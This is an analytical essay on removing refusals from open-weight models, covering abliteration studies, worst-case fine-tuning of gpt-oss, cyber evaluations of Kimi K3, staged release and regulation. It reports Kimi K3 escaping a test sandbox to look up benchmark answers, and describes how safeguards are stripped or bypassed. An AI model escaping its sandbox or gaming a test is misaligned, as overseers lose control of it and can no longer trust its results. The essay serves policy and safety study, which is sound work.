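*Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) measured both willingness and competence in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. It used 30 authorised security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, along with 20 ordinary tasks and 10 harmful requests. Removing a single refusal direction while the models ran raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47. The average score on the security tasks, where 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

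One reason for the small gain is that the models had refused few of the security tasks to begin with. Their refusal rate on these tasks fell from 17% to 11%. If a refused task scores nothing, the overall score is

score = share of tasks attempted × average score on attempted tasks

which gives 0.46 ≈ 0.83 × 0.55 before the change and 0.50 ≈ 0.89 × 0.56 after it. The models attempted a few more tasks and did them about as well as before. A model that had refused most of the tasks could have gained much more, so the result does not show that removing refusal generally adds little.

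The average also combines two gains with a loss. The largest model improved from 0.39 to 0.54 and the middle one from 0.53 to 0.59, so the smallest must have fallen from about 0.46 to about 0.37. In an earlier pilot with fewer tasks, all three models' scores had fallen, with the largest dropping from 0.61 to 0.53. With so few tasks, the choice of questions can determine whether removal appears to help or harm.

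The figures for unsafe compliance are also rough because they come from only 30 answers, with three models each given ten harmful requests. The number of unsafe answers rose from about 3 to about 14. The scoring rules counted an answer as unsafe if it described a procedure without refusing, but they did not check whether the procedure would work.

Still, the increase in unsafe compliance seems to be specific to the refusal direction. When Isaac and Gervais removed a random direction instead, unsafe compliance stayed at 0.10. Refusals of the security tasks fell to 11% in both cases. In these small models, removing the refusal direction mainly increased unsafe compliance.

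Training the models on examples of authorised security work improved their competence far more. The average security score rose to 0.87, with unsafe compliance at 0.13. Because the training examples were artificial, some of the gain may have come from the models learning the form of answer that the automatic scorer was built to detect. In a small check that ran the repaired code, a trained model passed two of four tasks, while the original model and the version without its refusal direction each passed one.

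Anthropic's researchers themselves stripped a much more capable model, GLM-5.3. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that the original model refused about 90% of the requests in three standard test sets, while the stripped version refused 3%, 2% and 12%. According to Anthropic, the edit did not significantly reduce the model's capabilities.

This is consistent with the results for the small models, whose average score on ordinary tasks also hardly moved, from 0.74 to 0.75. In both cases, removing refusal made the model more willing but left its general competence nearly unchanged, so its usefulness to an attacker depends on how competent it already was. A willing model that can barely repair a short program is of little use. GLM-5.3, however, wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, according to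 Stokel-Walker.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers or governments come to distrust open Chinese models. Wright argues that American worries about such models have at least as much to do with commercial rivalry as with safety. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to want an independent group to repeat the test, though the large drop in refusals is consistent with other groups' findings on other models.

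The Palo Alto start-up goes further than Anthropic, saying that the original model's reasoning, coding and agentic abilities "carry over unchanged". Similar test scores are not enough to support this. Fafuła's two abliterated models became more optimistic about share prices, a subject the originals had never refused to discuss. A stripped model might likewise change its judgement of whether a weakness is serious, which would affect a security tester using it, but nobody has tested this.

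A stripped model may also still recognise that a request is harmful. Anthropic published part of the written reasoning that its stripped GLM-5.3 produced when a user asked for help killing people. The reasoning listed ethical reasons for declining, set them aside and ended in a decision to help. This is one selected example and so weak evidence, but it is consistent with earlier experiments in which models encoded harmfulness and refusal separately.

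### The case for using stripped models

Authorised security testers have perhaps the strongest case for a model that does not refuse. A company hires them to attack its systems before criminals do, and their requests can look just like a criminal's. A model trained to refuse requests worded this way will therefore refuse some of the testers' requests too. Hadetskyi and colleagues cited this need as their reason for editing models up to the size of Kimi K2.

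When a model fails a security test, Isaac and Gervais point out, the evaluator cannot tell whether it lacked the ability or refused to use it. An evaluator who mistakes refusal for inability will underestimate what the model could do once someone removes its safeguards. Anthropic needed a stripped GLM-5.3 for that kind of assessment, and Fafuła needed stripped copies to find the side effects of removal. Isaac and Gervais kept their altered models private and released only the test materials and summary results, so research of this kind does not require publishing the models.

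Many ordinary customers also complained that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless requests related to cybersecurity or biology, according to Wright. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, to fight off an attacker after a commercial model had refused to help. That is a good reason to have open models available in an emergency, though not necessarily to strip them.

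Some of these users might only need to explain why they want help. In Isaac and Gervais's tests, telling the models that the work was authorised reduced refusals of security tasks from 17% to 11%, as much as removing the refusal direction did. Unsafe compliance was 0.07 with the explanation, compared with 0.47 after removal. But an explanation may not work on models that refuse more firmly, and models that are too easily persuaded will also accept false explanations, as those in the terrorism pilot often did.

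A developer can avoid this problem by checking who the customer is, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5.2. That suits established companies better than independent researchers, who may not qualify, and it does not help testers whose clients forbid sending data to an outside service. They have good reason to run a model on their own machines, and might reasonably prefer one trained for authorised security work to one that will answer anything.

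The developer of one removal tool, who calls refusal training "censorship", told Stokel-Walker that stripping a model just turns it into "an answering machine". The description is fair in that the edit gives the model no aim of its own, but it does not settle whether a site should distribute the stripped model to people whose intentions nobody has checked. Arditi said he felt "a bit torn" about it.

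### Evidence of misuse

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* of a "marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The warning concerned software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Developers originally made these programs for authorised testing. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports for the news site The Record that attackers were combining them with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to models. Attackers reportedly used one of these programs to compromise the European Commission in October.

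According to the agency, attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them "no new capability" that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale, but they were also noisy and therefore easy to detect. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

The warning is evidence that attackers use open models, but it does not show that they use stripped ones. Martin quotes the agency on open models in general and mentions no case in which investigators identified a stripped copy. Attackers who bought resold access may have been using closed models, and others may have used open models as published.

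Tests of GLM-5.3 show why that is plausible. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, the Anthropic study that tested the stripped copy, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Removing refusal was one of the techniques, but even the least successful one worked most of the time, so an attacker might have had little need for a stripped copy. A stripped copy would then mainly save time and repeated attempts, which still matters to someone running thousands of automated attacks.

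According to Wright, Anthropic considers it likely that both governments and other groups will use models like GLM-5.3 to cause real harm. This forecast covers capable open models with weak safeguards as well as stripped ones. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a research demonstration in which a team used an uncensored model to develop ransomware, but this doesn't show that criminals have done the same.

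Tech Against Terrorism keeps a record of real plots and attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. By July 2026 it listed more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The published totals don't separate stripped models from ordinary ones. They also don't show how many of the attacks would have gone ahead without AI, so the death toll doesn't measure the harm AI added.

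The organisation argues that a stripped model on private hardware is close to ideal for terrorists, because they tend to favour technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and because no company can watch them use it or withdraw access. Sceptics reply that generative AI has so far done more to make terrorists efficient than to transform what they do, and that many of the expected threats remain hypothetical. Both could be right, since a tool that suits terrorists may still help them little if the harder parts of an attack are getting materials, recruiting people and avoiding arrest.

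The lack of known cases is weak evidence that stripped models are harmless, because their misuse is unusually hard to detect. In September 2026, Anthropic reported several attempts over the previous eight months to use Claude for work on biological weapons or on software for conventional weapons, such as guided rockets. Anthropic could detect these attempts because the requests passed through its service. If someone ran a stripped model at home, investigators could usually identify the model only by recovering the person's computer or getting an account from someone involved.

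## Kimi K3 and the decision to release weights

Once people can download a model, its developer has little control over what they do with it, so the developer's main decision comes before release. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, faced that decision in July 2026 with a much stronger model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes K3 as the first open model of its size, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and ranks it behind only two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. The company began serving K3 to customers on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. For the eleven days in between, K3 was in effect a closed model that outsiders could test and Moonshot could still change or hold back.

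### What testers found before the weights came out

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used those days to test K3's hacking ability. They published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot released the weights.

One test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

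One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. Someone with their own copy of the model can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the failed attempts might reveal the attacker.

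K3 was further behind at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. The testers used 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gave credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results. K3 kept long attacks on track much more reliably than GLM-5.2, but had no verified successes on the harder of two sets of tasks.

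UK AISI and CAISI also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. The testers had to switch off system-level safeguards to measure what the closed US models could do.

### What was known about tampering

The joint assessment reports no attempt to remove K3's refusals or to train it further. Removing refusals might have added little to the hacking tests, because K3 already attempted hacking tasks. But K3 may refuse requests about biological weapons much more firmly, and a hacking test doesn't show how well those refusals would withstand attempts to remove them. It also doesn't show how much K3 could improve at hacking with further training, which outsiders could attempt only once they had the weights.

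There seems to be no published study of refusal removal on K3 itself. Hadetskyi and colleagues weakened the refusals of the related Kimi K2 and found that a model's size did not predict how much refusal it lost, so K3's size is no reason to think its refusals would be harder to remove. Uploaders have also stripped the refusals from K3's successor, K3.1. Judging from how many other open-weight models have lost their safeguards, a competent team could probably strip most of K3's.

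K3's size limits who can run a stripped copy. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. This protection ends once a company with enough hardware strips the model and sells access to it, as the Palo Alto start-up did with GLM-5.3.

Problems can also come to light after a model's weights are released. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) mentions that in August K3 escaped from a sandbox meant to isolate it during testing and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can try to train this behaviour out of later models, but not out of the copies of K3 that people already have.

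### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI had taken a different approach a year earlier, when its researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explain that other developers had mostly reported how often a model refuses unsafe requests. Those refusal rates measure the model as released, but a determined attacker will modify it.

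They first used extra reinforcement learning to remove refusals, rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained it in harmful skills. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory procedures with errors that it had to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges from security competitions. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

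Refusals can hide a model's ability. On long written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused. After the harmful training, it scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%, though it was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The training made little difference to hacking performance. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. No version completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

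The altered model did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability, though it beat o3 by one point on one biology test. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model, with a browser. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models, and released it.

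OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. Some make gpt-oss look worse than it is relative to rival open models. For instance, they did not give the rivals the same harmful training, so the rivals' worst-case scores would probably be higher than those reported. Other weaknesses make gpt-oss look safer than it is. They used small training sets and simple tools, and they did not try adding back the text on hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. Attackers will also be able to use better methods on the same weights in later years.

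Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and an attacker would not need a budget of millions for either. This suggests that testers could learn a lot from a much cheaper rehearsal than OpenAI's.

### Has any developer published a removal test?

In July 2026, Adam Hadley, the executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, wrote that he knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published an attempt to remove the model's safeguards. OpenAI did publish such an attempt for gpt-oss. It removed the model's refusals, reported that almost none were left, and outlined its method.

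OpenAI's test fits Hadley's description of the one he wanted, in which a developer tries to remove its own guardrails and publishes what happened. However, he was writing about abliteration, and OpenAI used further training. Its test would not count if he meant only the deletion of refusal directions, but the choice of method doesn't matter to an attacker who wants the refusals removed.

His complaint is still close to the truth. Casper and colleagues, who surveyed mainly models from 2025, knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release. A single case does not make such testing an established practice, and there is no sign of a similar test for K3.

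### Judging a release by what it adds

OpenAI's decision rested largely on marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what existing models and sources already make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

On this view, removing a new model's refusals matters little because people could already remove those of earlier models. A new model is a problem only if it helps them more than the earlier ones do. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do so little after releasing the weights. But since nobody can reverse a release, there could also be reason to put more weight on the total risk instead.

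GLM-5.2 is a fairer baseline for K3's marginal risk than the best closed models, because anyone could already download GLM-5.2 and strip its safeguards. K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 in the simulated network, so its release did add to what was freely available. K3 looks weak next to the best closed models, but the testers had switched off those models' safeguards, which an ordinary attacker can't do.

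Moonshot made a marginal-risk argument of its own in October, when it introduced K3.1 Pro. According to Constantin, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the open release would not add to what freely available models could already do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the release version solved 81%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, solved 85.7%. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls the company's account frank and unusual for a product launch.

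By that comparison, K3.1 Pro adds nothing to the risk. Yet K3 had solved only 33.3% of the same tasks three months earlier. With the cuts, Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had and kept the rest. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that if developers judge each release only against the latest rival, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any one looking like a large step. They recommend considering absolute risk as well.

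It is also unclear how hard the cuts would be to undo. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, so an attacker could try to supply the missing part of that training. OpenAI's poor results with gpt-oss suggest this may be difficult, but gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because of general weaknesses, and K3.1 Pro is far stronger.

### Two models that refuse equally often

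Suppose two developers are about to publish models, called Ash and Birch, that look identical in tests so far. Each model refuses 95 of 100 requests for help with breaking into a network, and answers 98 of the 100 after testers remove its refusals.

The testers next give both stripped models 50 practice break-ins. Ash completes 2 and Birch completes 30. Multiplying willingness by competence, as Dombrowski and colleagues do, gives

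Ash: 0.98 × 0.04 ≈ 0.04

Birch: 0.98 × 0.60 ≈ 0.59

The best open model already available completes 28 of the 50 when stripped, which gives 0.98 × 0.56, or about 0.55.

Someone who looks only at marginal risk could publish both models, because Birch is just 0.04 above what people can already download, while someone who looks at the absolute level might publish only Ash. A rule requiring refusals to survive a removal test would block both, although Ash is nearly useless to an attacker. If five later models each improve on the one before by 0.04, the level rises from 0.59 to 0.79, even though no release adds more than Birch did.

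This is why some researchers would judge an open-weight model as if it had no refusals at all. Casper and colleagues argue that testers can't fully assess the risks without tampering with the model, by fine-tuning it, steering it or editing its weights. They worry that without such tests, developers will have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that improve the results. A refusal rate still helps predict how the model will treat people who use it as published, including those who ask for something harmful on impulse, but it doesn't measure what a determined person could get from the model.

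### Requiring tests and releasing in stages

Hadley wants every developer of a frontier open-weight model to try to remove the model's safeguards and publish the findings. If the safeguards can be removed and the model is highly capable, he thinks the proportionate response may be a controlled release or no release. His proposal would therefore allow Ash's release. But it needs a definition of "highly capable", and people who accept the test are most likely to disagree about that definition.

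It also needs a standard test. Casper and colleagues note that the available toolkits cover only some kinds of tampering and that results change with the details of the attack. A developer could choose a weak attack and mislead readers by accurately reporting that most refusals survived. OpenAI avoided this problem by removing the refusals and then measuring what the model could do.

A staged release gives developers time to act on results. They can start with a small group of testers or a hosted service, watch how people use the model, and publish the weights later. Moonshot followed this pattern, serving K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights and planning a gap of about twelve days for K3.1 Pro. But each time it announced the deadline for the weights on the first day, and there is no sign that it made publication depend on what testers found. An attacker who knew the weights were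 coming could also wait for them.

Some intermediate stages could last longer. A developer can publish part of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody else can run the whole model on their own. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, but it is poorly understood how the difficulty grows with the size of the model or of the hidden part. A developer can also publish the model in encrypted form, so that only the developer can prepare inputs for it. Current encryption methods handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and K3 is tens of thousands of times larger.

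### Duties for hosts

Hadley would also put duties on the companies between a published model and its users, including sites that distribute model files and services that run models for customers. He thinks the services that run models are especially well placed to check customers who use stripped models at scale.

Checks by the owners of rented hardware would probably work better for K3 than for a small model. Anyone can run a stripped model with 8 billion parameters at home, without a host. Very few people can run 2.8 trillion parameters without renting hardware, so the checks would cover most people who want to run a stripped K3. They would not cover governments or well-funded criminal groups, and a host in a country that doesn't require the checks could take the remaining customers.

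Hosts would also have to recognise a stripped model when the uploader does not label it. Casper and colleagues describe methods that infer from the weights alone which model a file descends from. These could identify an unlabelled file as a copy of K3, but a host would still have to test whether it refuses harmful requests. Hugging Face hosts millions of models, so it would need to automate these checks or concentrate on the most capable models.

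### The case for continuing to publish

None of these proposals amounts to a ban. Hadley himself says the future of AI probably depends on open weights. With open weights, a government that will never build a frontier model can run one on its own machines, under its own law. No supplier can withdraw the model later, which protects these governments but also lets attackers keep their access.

Another argument for releasing weights is that it helps research. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent groups do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Most of what is known about refusal directions also comes from open-weight models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the related argument that open release lets more people audit a model and find its weaknesses together.

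That argument is more convincing for ordinary software, whose users mostly want to install fixes, than for refusals. The research can still improve the next model and help the outside world prepare for what the current one can do.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

The main US federal measure is voluntary and leaves out open models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that provides for voluntary disclosure of "covered frontier models" before release, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers who take part give the government up to 30 days to review a model. Tom's Hardware reports that a classified benchmark determines which models qualify and that the order does not require licensing or approval.

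In August, officials showed companies the framework for carrying out the order. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. Officials told the companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

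The government had still not published the framework in September, and Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the exemption for open models has changed. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers worry about the framework despite the exemption, because they fear that rules written with a few large companies will strengthen those companies' position.

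A separate accord followed on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai signed, so the accord does not apply to the developers of the Chinese models discussed here.

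States have gone further than the federal government. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, while a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

The European Union has binding rules that do reach open models. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, excuses developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

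operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

A model that uses 60 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. A model like K3 uses only a small part of its network for each token, so its total number of parameters is not enough to determine whether it crosses the threshold.

Developers of models above the threshold must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing. The Act does not specifically require a removal test, though a regulator could reasonably expect one for an open-weight model. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this would do little about copies already on private machines.

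These duties mostly don't apply to people who remove a model's refusals. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute, and deleting a refusal direction uses almost no compute.

### How far open models are behind

The US exemption matters more if open models are close to the closed ones that the government reviews. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. It warned, however, that open models might not match the latest jumps in closed models' ability. For general ability, Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put open models 6 to 12 months behind.

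The newest open models may be closer to the best closed models. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 66.4% and 58.2%. But a score on one coding test can't be converted into a lag in months, and according to Constantin, Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models at exploiting software flaws.

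If open models stay within a year of closed ones, an ability that the US government reviews in a closed model for up to 30 days could appear some months later in an open-weight model that gets no review under the same framework. Defenders can use those months to repair software and prepare for attacks, but only if they know which abilities are coming, and testing closed models is one of the few ways to find out.

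## The release of interpretability tools and findings

Researchers who study refusal must decide what to release, as model developers do, though on a smaller scale. Their work produces findings, code and sometimes altered models, and attackers can use much of it as easily as defenders can.

### Two decisions about refusal removal

Arditi and colleagues released their code after publishing the finding in a preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. In the paper, they conceded that their method made removing refusals slightly easier, since it needs no training or collection of harmful answers, and estimated that it would cost under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. They judged that this did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. They also thought that evidence of how fragile the safeguards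 were would help inform policy.

The comparison with fine-tuning holds for cost, since Lermen and Rogers-Smith had spent less than $200 on a model of the same size the year before, and anyone with a serious purpose could afford either sum. But cost is a poor predictor of how many people will use a method. The number of modified models grew fastest in the second half of 2024, after practitioners had turned the method into ready-made workflows, although major model releases also contributed. Even if a simpler method doesn't help the most skilled attackers, it can make removal practical for people who would never have set up a training run.

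Young faced the same question in November 2026, with 46 edited versions of the ten models in his comparison. He published 36 openly, restricted access to five and withheld five. The withheld files are all versions of Gemma 2 27B. He withheld them because Google's terms for that model forbid "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters", so he could not say that he was allowed to redistribute them. He released his edited versions of the newer Gemma 4, whose licence permits redistribution.

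The five gated files are versions of OLMo 2 32B, the only one of the ten models for which he found no stripped copy online. The case for caution was strongest here, because his files added something that people could not already download. The gate records who has the files, but it approves every request automatically, so anyone with an account can get them. The strictest limit applied to a different model, which other people had already stripped and posted.

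For the remaining models, Young argues that comparable files were already available. He does not claim that those files are equally effective, since he had tested public copies of only five of the nine models that had them. He also says release lets other researchers check his results on the exact files he tested, which matters because some of his edits came out slightly different when he rebuilt them on other hardware. It also lets them test defences and detectors against a fixed set of edited models. He kept the models' answers to harmful requests private.

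### What each kind of release saves an attacker

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test suite for jailbreaks, proposes that release decisions consider whether the material only documents a weakness or "materially" reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. For work on refusal, that depends on exactly what the researcher publishes.

| Released material | What an attacker still has to do | What defenders gain |
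|---|---|---|
| A finding | Write code for a particular model and get it to work | Knowledge of the weakness and a target for defences |
| General analysis code | Adapt it to removal and check the result | Experiments that others can repeat |
| A library of features | Find relevant features and a way to exploit them, in the models covered | Detailed study of models that few could afford to analyse |
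| An automated removal tool | Choose a model and supply the computing power | A tougher test for defences |
| An altered model | Download and run it | A fixed example for measuring abilities and testing detectors |

Automated tools help attackers mainly by reducing the skill they need, because the tools do the trial and error. Someone with the hardware to run a 70-billion-parameter model can easily afford a $5 edit but may not know how to make one. For Young's larger models, a search for a direction-based edit took a median of 18 minutes.

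Such a tool can also expose a weak defence. Judging by Muhamed and colleagues' results, developers who tested ReFAT only against a standard removal would trust a defence that barely works against an automated search.

The categories also run into one another, because one person can turn a finding into an altered model and post it for everyone else. Suppose that 100 people could carry out an edit from a written description, and that each independently has a 1% chance of posting the result. The chance that at least one does so is

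1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If published code raises the number of capable people to 1,000, the chance that at least one of them posts a stripped copy exceeds 99.99%. These numbers are invented, but the real supply of stripped copies depends on a few people, since a handful of accounts serve most of the downloads. Withholding code can reduce the chance that anyone posts a copy, or delay the first one, but once a copy is online, the number of people who could have made it hardly matters.

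### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind has made the largest releases of feature tools. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the company's Gemma 2 models. Together they have over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Neel Nanda, who supervised the refusal study, is a co-author.

Google DeepMind released its autoencoders because such tools take a lot of compute to make. Finding a refusal direction takes very little, but *Gemma Scope* (2024), the announcement of the release, reports that training the autoencoders took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Few university groups could afford that. The Qatar group, for example, depended on autoencoders that other people had published.

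Gemma Scope's successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, came out in December 2025 and covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) says that, to its knowledge, this is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab, with over a trillion trained parameters. It also includes transcoders, which imitate the computation inside a layer so that analysts can trace how one feature leads to another (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Outside researchers have used the release. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for instance, draws on it to study what fine-tuning changes inside a model.

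The first release dealt mainly with base models, which have had no refusal training. The second includes matching tools for the chat version of every model, and the announcement lists refusal mechanisms and jailbreaks among the behaviours to study. Leaving out the chat tools would probably have protected little, because Lieberum and colleagues had already found that autoencoders trained on a base model worked almost as well on its chat version.

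Both papers list problems that the tools might help to solve, including detecting or fixing jailbreaks and finding new ones. Developers look for new jailbreaks in order to fix them, but an attacker could use the same search. Neither paper discusses misuse in its main text. The two announcements don't discuss it either, nor does the Google DeepMind team's forum post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which advises readers on which autoencoders to choose for steering.

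There is little evidence that the tools have helped attackers, who can find a refusal direction more easily by subtracting averages. Google DeepMind didn't make this argument itself, so outsiders can't tell whether it judged the risk small or never considered it.

Gemma 2 is released under the terms that led Young to withhold his files, but the autoencoders for it have a permissive licence that allows almost any use with credit. Looking at features also takes little skill. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), an interactive demonstration, lets visitors explore safety-relevant features of Gemma 3 27B in a browser. Removing a model's refusals, however, takes much more than looking at its features.

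Smaller groups have given brief reasons for similar releases. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) answers a standard checklist question about safeguards by stating that its autoencoders have "no demonstrated dual-use risk" and that it releases no new model with high potential for misuse. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. The paper also notes that the autoencoders are for small and medium-sized models, so its answer may not hold for a library covering a model as capable as Kimi K3.

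### The debate since 2023

In 2023, before any of these releases, researchers were already debating whether to publish interpretability work. They worried mostly that understanding neural networks would help companies build more powerful ones, rather than help attackers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists malicious exploitation among the risks of interpretability, alongside false confidence and failures in deployment.

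*If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, an essay from that year, supports the research but argues that not all of it should stay open indefinitely. The author guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would speed up AI development, and that secrecy would hinder the field's growth. But in the author's view, a field successful enough to make AI much safer would first find serious improvements in capability, and would need to go private before finding them. The essay proposes a network of researchers across organisations who promise not to use their understanding to advance capabilities and share their work freely with each other.

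The commenter 1a3orn replied that this underestimates the harm of secrecy, which would be small if a single insight solved interpretability but far greater if the field progresses through software that thousands of people use, complain about and improve. Another participant argued in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a forum discussion from April 2023, that publishing was clearly worthwhile because so few people worked on interpretability compared with the number building more capable systems. Nanda thought the choice of research mattered more than the rules for publishing it, since work that would do direct harm if published was probably not worth doing.

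Others in the discussion wanted more caution. One participant argued that understanding a network helps people align it about as much as it helps them improve it, so tools too weak for one purpose are also too weak for the other. He therefore expected the tools of the time to be "quite safe".

The refusal direction counts against this argument if the argument is extended from capabilities to safeguards. Arditi and colleagues could use the direction to remove refusals even though they could not say what it represented. Researchers who wait for interpretability to become powerful before they worry about publication could miss other cases in which a safeguard can be disabled before it is well understood.

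1a3orn's argument has held up better. Yu and colleagues published a defence against attacks that remove refusals in the same year as the finding, and other researchers followed with defences based on longer refusals, aliases and decoys. Young lists another that makes the model give false answers to most hazardous requests, on the assumption that attackers will remove its refusals. Many of these defences fail against attackers who adapt to them, so the benefit is smaller than the number of papers suggests. Still, outsiders could find those failures only because the attacks and defences were public.

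### Whether withholding would have worked

If Arditi and colleagues had withheld their result, another group would probably have found it, since Zou, Rimsky and their colleagues had already come close. Nobody can say how long that would have taken. A delay of some months might have kept a simple method from casual users, but it would have helped more if developers had used the time to prepare. To do that, they would have needed to know about the problem, and a warning to every developer of open-weight models would have been hard to keep secret.

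In 2026 the case for withholding this method is weaker still, because free automated tools and thousands of stripped models already exist. Leaving the code out of a new paper on the same edit makes the results harder to check and barely hinders attackers.

The same reasoning does not cover something new, such as an attack that defeats a previously effective defence, or the first stripped copy of a capable model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and published methods don't have one either. Researchers who hold something back can still publish it later, which is a reason to wait when the size of the harm is unclear, though defenders remain uninformed in the meantime.

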